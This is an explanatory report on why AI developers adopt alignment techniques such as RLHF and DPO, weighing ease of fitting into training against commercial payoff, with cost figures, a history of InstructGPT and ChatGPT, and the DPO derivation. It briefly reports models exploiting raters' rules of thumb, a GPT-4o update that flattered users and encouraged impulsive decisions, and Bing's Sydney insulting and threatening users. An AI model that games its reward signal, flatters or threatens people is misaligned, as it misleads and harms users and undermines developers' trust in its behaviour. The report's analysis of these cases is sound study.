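# Why AI developers adopt alignment techniques: ease of fitting into training, or commercial payoff

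## The two explanations and what each predicts

An alignment technique is a method for making an AI model behave as its developers and users intend, such as by following instructions or refusing to help with a crime. Researchers have proposed many, and a few became standard at the companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These include reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers; direct preference optimisation (DPO), a simpler related method; and refusal training, which teaches a model to decline certain requests. Many others have stayed in research papers or been used in only one company's products.

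One explanation is that developers adopt techniques that require little change to their existing training process. Another is that they adopt techniques that make a product more useful and easier to sell. If the first is right, anyone designing a safety technique for companies to use should spend extra time making it easy to add. If the second is right, companies will choose what to adopt based on what customers like, however easy or hard the techniques are to add.

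### How developers train a language model

In pretraining, the long first stage, a developer feeds a model trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make it better at predicting the next token. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review guided by over 100 experts, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has absorbed a great deal of knowledge but only continues text, so it may respond to a question with more questions.

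Developers can already work on alignment at this stage by choosing which text to use. They can filter out virology papers so that the model is less able to help with a biological weapon, or add documents in which AI systems behave well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists high cost, errors and damage to dataset quality among the problems with filtering.

Many developers now follow pretraining with midtraining, a shorter stage on selected data. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) states that midtraining typically uses 100 to 500 billion tokens, with a large share of science, mathematics and code, and is meant to prepare the model for later reinforcement learning.

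Post-training consists of the later training stages that shape how the model behaves. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Adding an alignment technique at this point can be as simple as adding examples, such as a harmful request followed by a polite refusal.

The next stage is preference training, in which people or another model compare pairs of answers and the developer trains the model towards the preferred ones. In RLHF, the developer first uses the comparisons to train a reward model that predicts which answer people prefer, then uses reinforcement learning to make the language model produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Early RLHF used an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) for the second step. DPO trains the language model directly on the comparisons with one loss function (the formula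 for the error that training reduces), so it needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. In both methods, the model's alignment comes mostly from the raters' preferences.

Developers have since added more reinforcement learning, with rewards that a computer can check, such as whether a program runs or a sum is correct. They can add safety rewards at this stage too. After training, developers build the model into a product, where they can add further techniques without changing the model, such as a filter on what users type and what the model answers.

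Few companies publish what each training stage costs. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the figures for a model with 32 billion parameters from the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining and midtraining took about 47 days on as many as 1,024 graphics processors (GPUs), and SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning together took about 9 days. The total cost was $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour. The main pretraining run used nearly a million GPU-hours, while four SFT runs, done in parallel to find the best learning rate, together used about 37,000. A developer can therefore rerun SFT to try a new technique for less than 4% of the cost of another pretraining run, and can remove the technique just as cheaply if it disappoints.

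Any technique that adds a stage to post-training still adds settings to search and another possible source of failure. Ettinger and colleagues ran each stage several times because theory gives little guidance on the settings. Their DPO sweep needed about 18 hours of computing but took several days on an unstable cluster, and their reinforcement learning runs lost at least a day to instability.

The pipeline also keeps changing. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes four weeks of reinforcement learning on 10,500 GPUs, in which the model made over 100 million attempts at tasks. A developer already training at that scale can add another reward with little extra work, but one that has never run reinforcement learning would have to build the infrastructure first.

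### Pipeline fit, commercial payoff and adoption

Pipeline fit is how little new code, infrastructure, data collection, skill and time a technique needs, given what a developer already runs at that date. The date matters because fit can improve as a developer builds up data and code to reuse. For example, OpenAI used RLHF to train InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3, to follow instructions. Jan Leike, who then led alignment work at OpenAI, wrote in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, soon after ChatGPT came out, that the alignment pipeline for GPT-3 had taken about 9 months. By the time he wrote, OpenAI could produce a pretty good model within 3 months because the steps were much the same and it could reuse much of the data and code.

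At any given time, a technique can also fit one developer's training better than another's. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes an experiment in which the same reinforcement learning recipe strongly improved the reasoning of Alibaba's Qwen model but failed entirely on Meta's Llama. Qwen's midtraining, unlike Llama's, had included plenty of text with worked reasoning.

Commercial payoff is the gain in users, revenue or product quality that a developer can expect from a technique, minus any loss of these. For example, according to Leike, most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to base models of similar size.

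This report counts the costs of building and training a technique against its fit with training, and the costs of running it in the product against its commercial payoff. For a filter that checks every message, the months engineers spend building it count against fit, while the computing bill for each message, which the developer pays for as long as the product exists, counts against payoff. Without this rule, anyone could explain why a technique went unused by choosing whichever kind of cost supported their view.

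Adoption means use in a deployed model, not in a published experiment or a prototype. An explanation may account for adoption by one developer but not by most large developers, or the reverse.

### Three alignment taxes

An alignment tax is any disadvantage of building an aligned model instead of an unaligned one. Leike divided it into three kinds. A development tax is the effort and expense of aligning the model, in researchers' time, computing, and pay for the people who give feedback. A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time needed to turn a pretrained model into a sufficiently aligned one. A performance tax is anything the aligned model does worse than the unaligned baseline.

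Development and time-to-deployment taxes measure pipeline fit, and lower taxes mean better fit. Leike roughly guessed that InstructGPT cost 5 to 20% as much to develop as GPT-3. He added that most of that cost did not depend on model size, so the tax should shrink as a share of the budget as models grow. Delay might also lose sales, since customers might have paid for the unaligned model in the meantime, but it belongs under fit because it comes from the work of building the model.

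The performance tax measures payoff with the sign reversed. Leike proposed a way to convert it into money. Suppose the unaligned model reaches some level of performance with one run per task, and the aligned model falls short. The developer can often close the gap with best-of-n sampling, running the aligned model n times and keeping the best answer. If the aligned model needs T% more computing to match the unaligned model's performance, the tax is T%. A model that always requires best-of-2 needs two runs instead of one, so its tax is 100%.

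Leike's second example contains a slip. The model needs best-of-4 on 10% of tasks, and he gives the tax as 4 × 10% = 40%. But the other 90% of tasks still cost one run each, as a reader pointed out. The average cost per task is

0.10 × 4 + 0.90 × 1 = 1.3 runs

against 1 run for the unaligned model, which makes the tax 30%. In general, if a fraction p of tasks needs best-of-n, the tax is p(n − 1). Setting p = 1 and n = 2 gives back the 100% of the first example.

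This measure works for a model that has become a little less accurate, but it works badly for one that refuses a legitimate request, since that model will probably refuse again on later tries. Leike thought standard benchmarks also missed how usable a model is. He put InstructGPT's tax on usability well below zero for most purposes, because base models "aren't trying to help you", though he warned that content restrictions might add a tax that his comparison left out. Payoff also includes more than performance. A model that does every task as well as before but no longer brings the company bad press has a performance tax of zero and a positive payoff.

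In a competitive market, Leike expected performance taxes to hold back adoption. If rivals start from equally capable pretrained models, customers who care about some capability will move to the company whose alignment techniques reduce it least. Business customers who connect to a model through a programming interface can switch easily, and he thought even a 10% tax might be prohibitive. His example was DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, which launched with stricter safeguards than its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and was used less. He conceded that the products differed in other ways, so the comparison is weak evidence. The argument also applies only where nobody enforces alignment standards on every company. If a law imposes the same tax on all competitors, none of them loses customers to a rival because of it.

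### The argument from fit

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, advise people who develop safety training techniques to "integrate their work into existing model training pipelines". Their method adds synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems to the training data, and they recommend it partly because it needs no new algorithm or architecture.

The advice is plausible because some changes to training take much more work than others. Developers can run new data through existing code, but a new algorithm needs someone who understands it, a search for good settings, and time on a cluster that other teams also want. On this view, most proposed techniques fail because no team has weeks to spare for them, and this happens before anyone has asked a customer about them.

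Tice and colleagues combine the two explanations. They write that developers are more likely to implement a technique with a low "safety tax", which they measure by "both implementation complexity and degradation in general capabilities". Implementation complexity concerns fit, while lost capability is a performance tax and belongs under payoff. Their own method is easy to add, but it lowered average benchmark scores by 2 to 4 percentage points. They offer their claim about implementation as advice, without a record of which techniques developers adopted and which they passed over, so it remains a hypothesis about how companies behave.

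### The argument from payoff

Alignment researchers long assumed that making AI safe would carry a penalty, called an alignment tax, and that the best anyone could hope for was a tax of zero. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, an essay that appeared soon after OpenAI released its o1 models in 2024, argues for techniques that make a model more capable by making it more aligned. Its main example is RLHF, which the key companies at the frontier have all adopted to some degree. The essay attributes this to RLHF being "competitively necessary" and considers "heartfelt concern" about human extinction an unlikely motive. For support, it quotes a 2022 Anthropic paper in which alignment training made large models more capable, while models below roughly 10 billion parameters lost some ability.

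A related term is the alignment windfall, an investment that a company expects to help align very powerful AI and also to improve its own finances within 3 to 12 months. Companies can only pursue the windfalls they know about. Start-ups often plan just a month or two ahead and firms keep their discoveries secret, so a profitable technique may go unused because nobody has noticed that it is profitable. A test of the payoff explanation should therefore look at the payoff developers expect, which may differ from the actual one.

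Some readers of *The case for a negative alignment tax* objected that RLHF raters reward answers both for being helpful and for being harmless, and that the commercial gain may come entirely from the helpfulness. On this view, if raters were told to ignore harm, the model would lose nothing that customers want, and might even appeal to them more, since refusals are a common complaint. The reply was that the gain in capability is integral to how RLHF works, and that GPT-4 differs from its base model in far more than what it refuses to say. That is true of RLHF as a whole, but it doesn't show that the harmlessness part has a commercial payoff, which needs separate evidence.

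Another reader raised opportunity cost. If a company could gain more capability by spending the same money elsewhere, alignment work carries a positive tax even when it improves the model. The reply was that some alignment techniques might be the cheapest way to gain certain capabilities. This may well be true of some techniques, but it has to be shown for each one. A payoff slightly above zero will not persuade a company that could use its engineers more profitably on other work.

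### Four combinations

A technique can have high or low fit and high or low payoff, which gives four combinations.

| | High payoff | Low or negative payoff |
|---|---|---|
| **High fit** | Fit explanation: adoption. Payoff explanation: adoption. | Fit explanation: adoption. Payoff explanation: no adoption. |
| **Low fit** | Fit explanation: no adoption. Payoff explanation: adoption. | Fit explanation: no adoption. Payoff explanation: no adoption. |

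These predictions are probabilistic, so either explanation can survive an exception or two. How strongly an outcome favours one explanation over the other depends on the ratio of its probabilities under the two. Suppose a technique is easy to add and good for business, and adoption has a 90% chance under both explanations. The ratio is 1, so adoption favours neither explanation. Now suppose the technique is easy to add but annoys customers, and adoption has an 80% chance under the fit explanation and a 20% chance under the payoff explanation. Adoption would then favour fit by 4 to 1, and neglect would favour payoff by the same margin.

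The explanations therefore predict different outcomes only in the two mixed cells, so only those cells hold diagnostic cases. Adoption supports the fit explanation when a technique has high fit and low payoff, and the payoff explanation when it has low fit and high payoff.

The other two cells can still show that both explanations are incomplete. If most large developers adopted a technique that was hard to build and made the product worse, there would have to be a third cause. A law might require the technique, or a company's leaders might think the danger serious enough to justify it. There would also have to be a third cause if developers neglected a technique that fit easily into training and had a high commercial payoff. Perhaps nobody had noticed the payoff, or a rival technique did the same job better. Third causes can operate in the mixed cells as well, where they are harder to spot.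 For example, a company that adopts an easy but unpopular safeguard may be doing so to satisfy a regulator, in which case its decision is little evidence that ease drives adoption.

Placing a technique in the table requires evidence other than its adoption. *The case for a negative alignment tax* comes close to circularity when it infers from the wide use of RLHF that companies needed it to compete. If use proves payoff, no case of adoption can count against the payoff explanation. Customers' preferences, benchmark scores and engineering costs are better evidence, especially when they date from before the decision to adopt. Timing matters even more for judging fit, because once a developer has built the machinery for a technique, the technique fits that developer's pipeline, however badly it fit when it was first proposed.

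## RLHF from 2017 to ChatGPT: a large payoff and a pipeline that had to be built

RLHF had low fit and high payoff when OpenAI built it, so its adoption is evidence for the payoff explanation. Researchers first used it in 2017 on simulated robots and Atari games, and OpenAI did not sell a language model trained with the full method until November 2022. But the people who built RLHF were mostly not trying to raise revenue, and OpenAI spent most of 2022 selling models trained with an easier substitute.

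### How OpenAI trained InstructGPT

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) give the fullest account of the method in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They started from GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, and hired about 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test. Training had three stages, each with its own prompts.

The first stage, SFT, used about 13,000 prompts. Contractors wrote the answers they would want to see, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. Across the three stages, most prompts came from customers who had tried an earlier InstructGPT on OpenAI's Playground, a web page for experimenting with models. For the first version, contractors had to write the prompts too, because customers seldom gave instructions to plain GPT-3.

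The second stage produced the reward model, from about 33,000 prompts. For each prompt, contractors ranked between four and nine answers. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so one ranking gave between 6 and 36 comparisons. The reward model, which had 6 billion parameters, takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns a score r(x, y). Call the preferred answer in a pair y_w and the other y_l. Training minimises the average over pairs of

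−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns a difference in scores into a probability. If the two scores are equal, the reward model is giving the preferred answer a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 1 means 73%, and a lead of 2 means 88%. Only differences count, so OpenAI shifted all the scores until the contractors' own answers averaged zero.

In the third stage, OpenAI used about 31,000 more prompts, with no human answers or rankings. The language model wrote an answer, the reward model scored it, and PPO adjusted the language model.

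PPO, which John Schulman and colleagues published in 2017, makes high-scoring answers more likely in small steps. A separate network, the value function, predicts the score. The advantage, A, measures how far the actual result beats that prediction. If A is positive, PPO makes the tokens in the answer more likely, and if A is negative it makes them less likely. Let ρ be a token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that wrote the answer. PPO maximises the average of

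min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

where the clip function holds ρ between the two limits. With ε at 0.2, a common setting, the model gains nothing by making a good token more than 20% likelier in one round. It then writes fresh answers and the next round begins.

Over many rounds the model could still wander a long way from where it started, so OpenAI subtracted a penalty from the reward:

r(x, y) − β log(π_RL(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x))

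Here π_RL is the probability that the model in training assigns to the answer, π_SFT is the probability that the SFT model assigns to it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the model in training is ten times as likely as the SFT model to give some answer, the penalty is β × log 10, or about 2.3β.

The penalty is there because the reward model only roughly predicts what people like. In a test on contractors whose rankings it had not seen, it picked the answer they preferred about 70% of the time. That is close to the 73% rate at which contractors agreed with one another, but the reward model still overrates many answers, and a language model trained hard enough to maximize its score will learn to produce them.

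PPO also made the model worse at some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. To counter this, OpenAI mixed in some of GPT-3's original training text, adding a term to the objective, weighted by γ, that rewarded the model for predicting that text. This reduced the declines on every test and put the model ahead of GPT-3 on one of them, though it still trailed on two reading tests and on translation. Raising β worked less well, since it greatly reduced the reward and never fully restored the scores.

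SFT needs one network, while the third stage needs four: the model in training, a frozen copy of the SFT model, the reward model and the value function.

### What RLHF cost to build

The computing was cheap. Ouyang and colleagues measured it in petaflop/s-days, where one unit is a day's work for a computer doing 10^15 operations a second. The 175-billion-parameter model took 4.9 for SFT and 60 for PPO with the pretraining mix, against 3,640 for GPT-3 itself:

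(4.9 + 60) / 3,640 ≈ 1.8%

This figure covers only the final runs and leaves out the reward model. Leike's rough guess of 5 to 20%, which also covers staff and contractors, is several times higher. The two percentages have different bases, so they can't be subtracted, but they suggest that staff and contractors cost more than compute.

The delay, too, came mostly from human work. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike listed the steps behind the nine months that OpenAI later cut to three: collecting prompts, collecting demonstrations, SFT, collecting comparisons, training reward models, reinforcement learning and human evaluation. These steps run one after another, and each typically needs some debugging.

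Several years of research preceded the nine months. Paul Christiano, who later led OpenAI's work on RLHF for language models, began working on the method there in 2017. He considered starting with simulated feedback, but his manager Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic, persuaded him to go straight to real people. A prototype that year, which used an older kind of language model, did not look promising enough to scale up. Christiano had hoped to finish a language-model version in the first half of 2018, but later judged that schedule about 2.5 times too optimistic. A larger team under Geoffrey Irving completed it in 2019. Christiano recalled that this took significant new infrastructure, because the team was working while GPT-2 was being developed and had to build the tools for handling large language models as it went.

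The 2019 method was also awkward to run. When OpenAI trained GPT-2 to write summaries, it used 60,000 four-way comparisons, and people had to judge new samples throughout training as the model changed, because showing them only samples from the original GPT-2 worked poorly. Training that has to wait for human judgments doesn't fit well into a pipeline built around fixed datasets.

OpenAI's next project, described in *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, followed much the same steps as InstructGPT. With length controlled for, people rated its 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries of news articles above the human-written ones in the dataset. Christiano thought the result looked ready for production. By the time of InstructGPT, most comparisons were between answers from SFT models and only some included answers from models in PPO training, so the contractors no longer had to keep pace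 with the reinforcement learning.

RLHF fitted badly into training in 2017, but by 2021 OpenAI's own researchers had made it fit tolerably well. The work cost little for a company that had already trained GPT-3. A rival would have lacked staff who could make reinforcement learning work on a language model, and the months they needed to do it.

### What customers gained

Contractors preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time on prompts from customers whose data OpenAI had kept out of training. Customers could already get part of this gain by putting a few worked examples in GPT-3's prompt, but contractors still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time when GPT-3 had that help. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only information from the source text, InstructGPT made things up about half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%).

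The most commercially important result was that contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the full GPT-3, which is over 100 times bigger. The smaller model costs far less to run for each answer, which raises its payoff. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on alignment was better value at that point than training larger models.

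OpenAI paid the contractors and gave them instructions, so their preferences might not match those of customers. Ouyang and colleagues checked the result in two ways. A second group of contractors, who had produced none of the training data, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. So did contractors judging answers to prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, which should have favoured the older model. Neither check measured sales. Leike's later statement that most customers preferred InstructGPT is closer to evidence of sales, but he gave no figure.

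OpenAI also compared InstructGPT with versions of GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN and T0, two large public collections of language tasks with instructions. This option would have been easier to add, because a developer could do it without hiring anyone. Ouyang and colleagues used about a million examples from each collection. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN version 78% of the time and to the T0 version 79% of the time. The public collections consist largely of tasks that a computer can grade, such as classification and question answering, which made up about 18% of customers' requests. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. OpenAI chose RLHF, which was harder to fit into training but had the higher payoff.

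All of this payoff came from helpfulness. Contractors put helpfulness first when they labelled training data, and the finished model complied with most harmful requests.

### What OpenAI put on sale

On 27 January 2022, OpenAI announced in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* that InstructGPT models had become the default on its API, the interface through which businesses use its models. It called this the first application of its alignment research to a product. Many people, including researchers who worked with the models every day, took the announcement to mean that OpenAI was now selling models trained with RLHF.

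A footnote to OpenAI's InstructGPT announcement said that the deployed models used a "similar but slightly different training method" on the same human feedback. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post by a researcher who had spent months attributing the odd behaviour of text-davinci-002 to RLHF, traces how the mistaken belief that RLHF was used to train the model spread. OpenAI later disclosed that it had trained text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 with FeedME, a method that doesn't use PPO. FeedME is supervised fine-tuning on answers written by contractors and on model-generated answers that contractors rated 7 out of 7. The first of these models that OpenAI listed as trained with PPO was text-davinci-003, released on 28 November 2022, two days before ChatGPT.

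| On the API | Models | Training after pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| January 2021, in beta | First InstructGPT | Imitating contractors' answers |
| January 2022, default | InstructGPT, including text-davinci-001 | Imitating contractors' answers and top-rated model answers |
| November 2022 | text-davinci-003 | Reward model and PPO |

OpenAI therefore added machinery to its products one piece at a time, and the piece that fitted worst into training came last. It had the PPO version working by January 2022 but still sold the simpler FeedME version, and did not explain why in the announcement. The obvious guess is that FeedME was easier to train, which would support the fit explanation, but it may also have been just as good at the time. The line between the two methods is also blurry. When someone asked Leike which models had written the top-rated answers, he replied that it was a mix of previously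 trained ones, and some of those may have been trained with PPO.

Developers can thus adopt human feedback and reinforcement learning separately. FeedME needs contractors, rating instructions and a supply of customer prompts, which a developer has to organise from scratch, but it doesn't need a reward model or PPO. OpenAI set up the human feedback work at least ten months before its customers saw any benefit from the reward model and PPO.

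### The dispute between Christiano and Habryka

In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release, Christiano defended his early work on RLHF against the charge that it had sped up dangerous AI by making models more profitable. He argued that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now", because imitation learning worked nearly as well and developers could fix the obvious problems with other hacks. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, said he was very confused by this, since he saw RLHF as approximately the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and ChatGPT had just set off a race between Google and Microsoft. He estimated that ChatGPT had led to roughly $10 billion of extra investment in AI and credited RLHF with most of it. He had been arguing for two years that RLHF removed a bottleneck to commercialisation.

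Christiano and Habryka both assumed that companies adopt what pays. Christiano said that RLHF "would have got done later when it mattered", meaning that companies would have turned to it once it was profitable. Habryka recalled Christiano arguing earlier that if RLHF were a commercial bottleneck, more people focused on capabilities would already be working on it. That argument holds only if companies can see a payoff before anyone has earned it, which was doubtful for a method that few people outside OpenAI had run on a language model.

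Their real disagreement was over how much RLHF adds to imitation. Christiano cited head-to-head comparisons he had seen of text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, which suggested "real but modest" differences. OpenAI's list of models, reproduced in *OpenAI models overview GPT 3 vs 4* (2023), describes 002 as similar in capability to 003 but trained by a different method. When 003 launched, Leike said that it scored higher on preference ratings "without being fundamentally more capable" than its base model, according to The Decoder's *GPT-3.5* (2022). OpenAI kept the price the same. The move to RLHF even made the models somewhat less capable on 21 standard language-understanding datasets.

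But standard datasets measure whether a model can do a task, and a chatbot's commercial value also depends on how it behaves when users try to embarrass its maker. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI, argued in the same discussion that a small difference in accuracy between 002 and 003 may be a poor guide to how profitable each will be once hostile users have access to it. Another commenter guessed that RLHF and supervised fine-tuning differ modestly in how well they produce good answers and more in how well they prevent bad ones, and that companies decide whether to launch a model largely by how well it avoids bad answers.

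Neither man cited a direct comparison by Ouyang and colleagues, in which InstructGPT beat their 175-billion-parameter SFT model 73.4% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. If imitation means copying contractors' answers, it worked much less well than RLHF, at least in the contractors' judgment. Christiano could fairly answer that text-davinci-002 also imitated top-rated model answers and was a stronger rival than the SFT model. But he would then be defending a kind of imitation that relies on human ratings, which makes it close to RLHF.

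ChatGPT's success is weaker evidence of RLHF's commercial payoff than Habryka supposed, because too many things changed at once to credit any one of them. UBS analysts estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January 2023, faster growth than they could recall for any other consumer internet product. Christiano attributed this to factors other than RLHF. He said that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk directly to users, whereas its earlier models were for developers, that anyone could try it easily, and that the public had not noticed how much models had improved since GPT-3. He thought supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect. Leike also said afterwards that the same basic models had been on the API for almost a year, but added that OpenAI had made ChatGPT more aligned with what people wanted from it. One user in the thread had found dialogues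 with text-davinci-002 unimpressive and felt on ChatGPT's first day that it was much better. But ChatGPT also seemed to remember more of a conversation, which may have had nothing to do with RLHF.

In February 2023 Microsoft launched a chatbot in its search engine Bing, which seemed to provide the missing test of a chatbot without RLHF. Under the name Sydney, it insulted and threatened users. In a comment on *Bing chat is blatantly aggressively misaligned*, Branwen guessed that Microsoft had taken an early GPT-4 and given it only supervised fine-tuning, because RLHF would have been hard to fit in. Microsoft had less than two and a half months after ChatGPT's launch, OpenAI was unlikely to share its feedback data, and no engineer with that deadline would choose reinforcement learning. "The first lesson of using DRL [deep reinforcement learning] is 'don't'," he wrote. Habryka took Sydney as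 a sign of what a chatbot without RLHF looks like, and called it economically unviable.

The guess was partly right. Microsoft later confirmed that the model was a version of GPT-4, and the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against releasing it without more training. The deadline argument is weaker than it looked, because Sydney was older than ChatGPT. Fortune (2023) found that a user in India had complained on Microsoft's support forum on 23 November 2022, a week before ChatGPT came out, that Sydney had told them "you are irrelevant and doomed". A manager on the Bing team wrote that earlier versions had run in several markets for a year. It is also unclear whether Microsoft skipped RLHF. Charles Duhigg later reported in the New Yorker, largely from Microsoft's side, that hundreds of workers had compared answers from its version of GPT-4, though Branwen suspected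 that this happened after the scandal.

Even if he was right about everything, Sydney would be a poor test of imitation, because it differed from ChatGPT in its base model and its access to live search results as well as its training. One commenter pointed out that Sydney repeated itself in a way that text-davinci-002 did not, and concluded that Microsoft had done its supervised fine-tuning badly. Sydney would be more informative as a case of adoption, since it would show a company skipping the hard part because of a deadline and facing public consequences. Ease of fitting into training would then explain what Microsoft did in early 2023, and commercial payoff would explain what it did next.

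Habryka has the stronger argument about how much RLHF improved quality, because people clearly preferred its answers to those from plain imitation. But Christiano has the stronger argument about ChatGPT's success. Nobody has shown how much revenue people's preference for RLHF answers was worth in 2022, and ChatGPT might have been nearly as famous if it had been trained only on good dialogues.

### Why OpenAI built it and others copied it

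Neither ease of fit nor commercial payoff explains why the first builders worked on RLHF. Christiano wanted it as a foundation for more ambitious alignment methods, such as debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge. He thought nobody could work on those methods until the basic version existed. Most machine learning researchers he talked to before 2017 considered training on expensive human judgements impractical. If they had run OpenAI's alignment team, the work would have stopped, as the fit explanation predicts. It continued because a few people thought the long-term danger justified it, which is the kind of third cause that can go unnoticed in a mixed cell.

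By 2022 the commercial and safety reasons for RLHF overlapped. OpenAI wrote in its January announcement that techniques that make models worse at tasks people care about are less likely to be used in products, and presented mixing in pretraining data as the solution. Its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, gave Axios a longer-term reason in *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). He said that following their operators' intentions matters more as AI systems become more powerful and make more important decisions.

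The first organisations to follow OpenAI had people with relevant experience. Leike's post names two other systems trained through the same steps, DeepMind's research chatbot Sparrow and Anthropic's assistant. DeepMind had worked on learning from human preferences for as long as OpenAI had. Several of Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, so Habryka declined to count Anthropic as an independent case. Anthropic published RLHF results in April 2022 as research into making assistants both helpful and harmless, and reported that RLHF did not lower larger models' scores on standard tests. Its reasons looked much like OpenAI's. The fit explanation would predict this early pattern, since the technique went first to the organisations most familiar with it.

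Google and Meta are better evidence on whether developers copied RLHF. Google had trained LaMDA, a conversational model, without RLHF, but in December 2023 it described RLHF as part of training its deployed Gemini models. It said post-training was meant to improve overall quality, strengthen skills such as coding, and meet its criteria for alignment and safety. Meta used RLHF for the chat versions of Llama 2 in July 2023, with more than a million human comparisons, over thirty times the number of prompts in OpenAI's reward-model dataset. Its researchers acknowledged that reinforcement learning was known for being unstable but said it had proved effective for its cost and time. They had also noticed that the model's answers were often as good as the ones their annotators wrote, so it made sense to pay people to choose between answers instead of writing more.

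Meta had reasons of both fit and payoff for using RLHF, which gave a better product and, past a certain quality, was also the cheaper way to get one. In September 2023, an article carried by the University of Nebraska Medical Center (2023) described RLHF as driving AI development across the industry and as the advance that did most to turn chatbots from a curiosity into mainstream technology.

The dates favour the payoff explanation, though less strongly than they might seem to. OpenAI published the recipe in January 2022, ChatGPT then changed what everyone expected to earn, and the copying by Google and Meta became public in 2023. But a rival that started on the day of publication and took nine months, as OpenAI had, would have finished in late October 2022, so it might have had nothing to sell before ChatGPT. Copying had also become easier by 2023, with a published recipe to follow and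 contractors who knew the work. Still, the fit explanation can't easily account for the scale of Meta's effort. Collecting over a million comparisons is a large addition to any pipeline, and FLAN and T0 were already available as alternatives.

### Rewarding approval

RLHF trains a model to produce whatever its raters reward, even when their judgment is flawed. OpenAI saw this as early as 2019, when the people judging GPT-2's summaries preferred a copy of an article's first three sentences to the model's own attempts. OpenAI suspected that its models did well partly by exploiting the simple rules of thumb that judges relied on.

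The same weakness appeared in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model, that made it strikingly sycophantic. It praised poor ideas, agreed with users' doubts and suspicions, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. The company explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

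Before the launch, the update had done well on OpenAI's standard tests and in trials with a small share of users. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific launch test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the good results, which it later called the wrong decision. A developer guided only by whether users approved of each answer would have kept the update. OpenAI withdrew it after a public outcry, so the approval it had measured was a poor guide to both commercial payoff and alignment. The same kind of training had made InstructGPT better. RLHF trains a model to please people, and how well it aligns the model depends on which people those are and over how long they are to be pleased.

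By 2026, preference training is one part of a longer post-training sequence. Some developers do it with DPO, and AI models now make many of the comparisons that contractors once made. Developers also use reinforcement learning far beyond RLHF, mostly on tasks where a computer can check the result. RLHF took OpenAI years to build, but it is now easy to add because the equipment for runs like Beam's is already in place. Anyone who looked only at a 2026 pipeline would mistake RLHF for a technique that had always been easy to fit into training.

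## Direct preference optimisation: the same goal with less machinery

DPO comes close to a controlled test of the two explanations because it pursues the same objective as RLHF and learns from the same kind of preference comparisons. The main difference is how much a developer has to build. If fit drives adoption, DPO should have spread quickly even without producing better models. It did spread quickly among developers who publish their models, although it produced slightly worse models than PPO in the most careful comparisons, which favours the fit explanation. The evidence is not clear-cut, though, because Meta said that DPO also gave it better results, an equally simple method from the same month did not catch on, and the companies with the strongest RLHF pipelines seem mostly to have stayed with reinforcement learning.

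### From the RLHF objective to a single loss

In *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues at Stanford started from the objective that PPO maximises in RLHF. For a prompt x, this is the average, over the answers y that the model writes, of

r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x))

This is the reward minus the drift penalty, as in InstructGPT's training, with π for the model in training. Researchers already knew that this problem has an exact solution:

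π*(y|x) = π_SFT(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The best model multiplies the SFT model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows with the answer's reward. Z(x) is the sum of these products over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose there are only two answers, the SFT model gives each a probability of 50%, and their rewards are 1 and 0. With β = 1, the best model gives the better answer a probability of e/(e + 1), or 73%. With β = 0.5, the penalty is weaker and that probability rises to 88%.

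Rewriting the objective in terms of π* shows why this is the best model. The objective becomes β log Z(x) minus β times the average of log(π/π*). That average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far π is from π*. It is never negative and is zero only when the two are identical. Z(x) doesn't depend on π, so the only way to improve the objective is to bring π closer to π*.

Nobody can compute π* directly for a language model, because Z(x) is a sum over every text the model could write. Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula round and solved it for the reward:

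r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

They then put this into the Bradley-Terry model, the formula σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) behind OpenAI's reward model. Both answers have the same prompt, so the awkward term β log Z(x) cancels. With the model in training in place of π*, the loss for one pair is

−log σ(β log(π(y_w|x) / π_SFT(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x) / π_SFT(y_l|x)))

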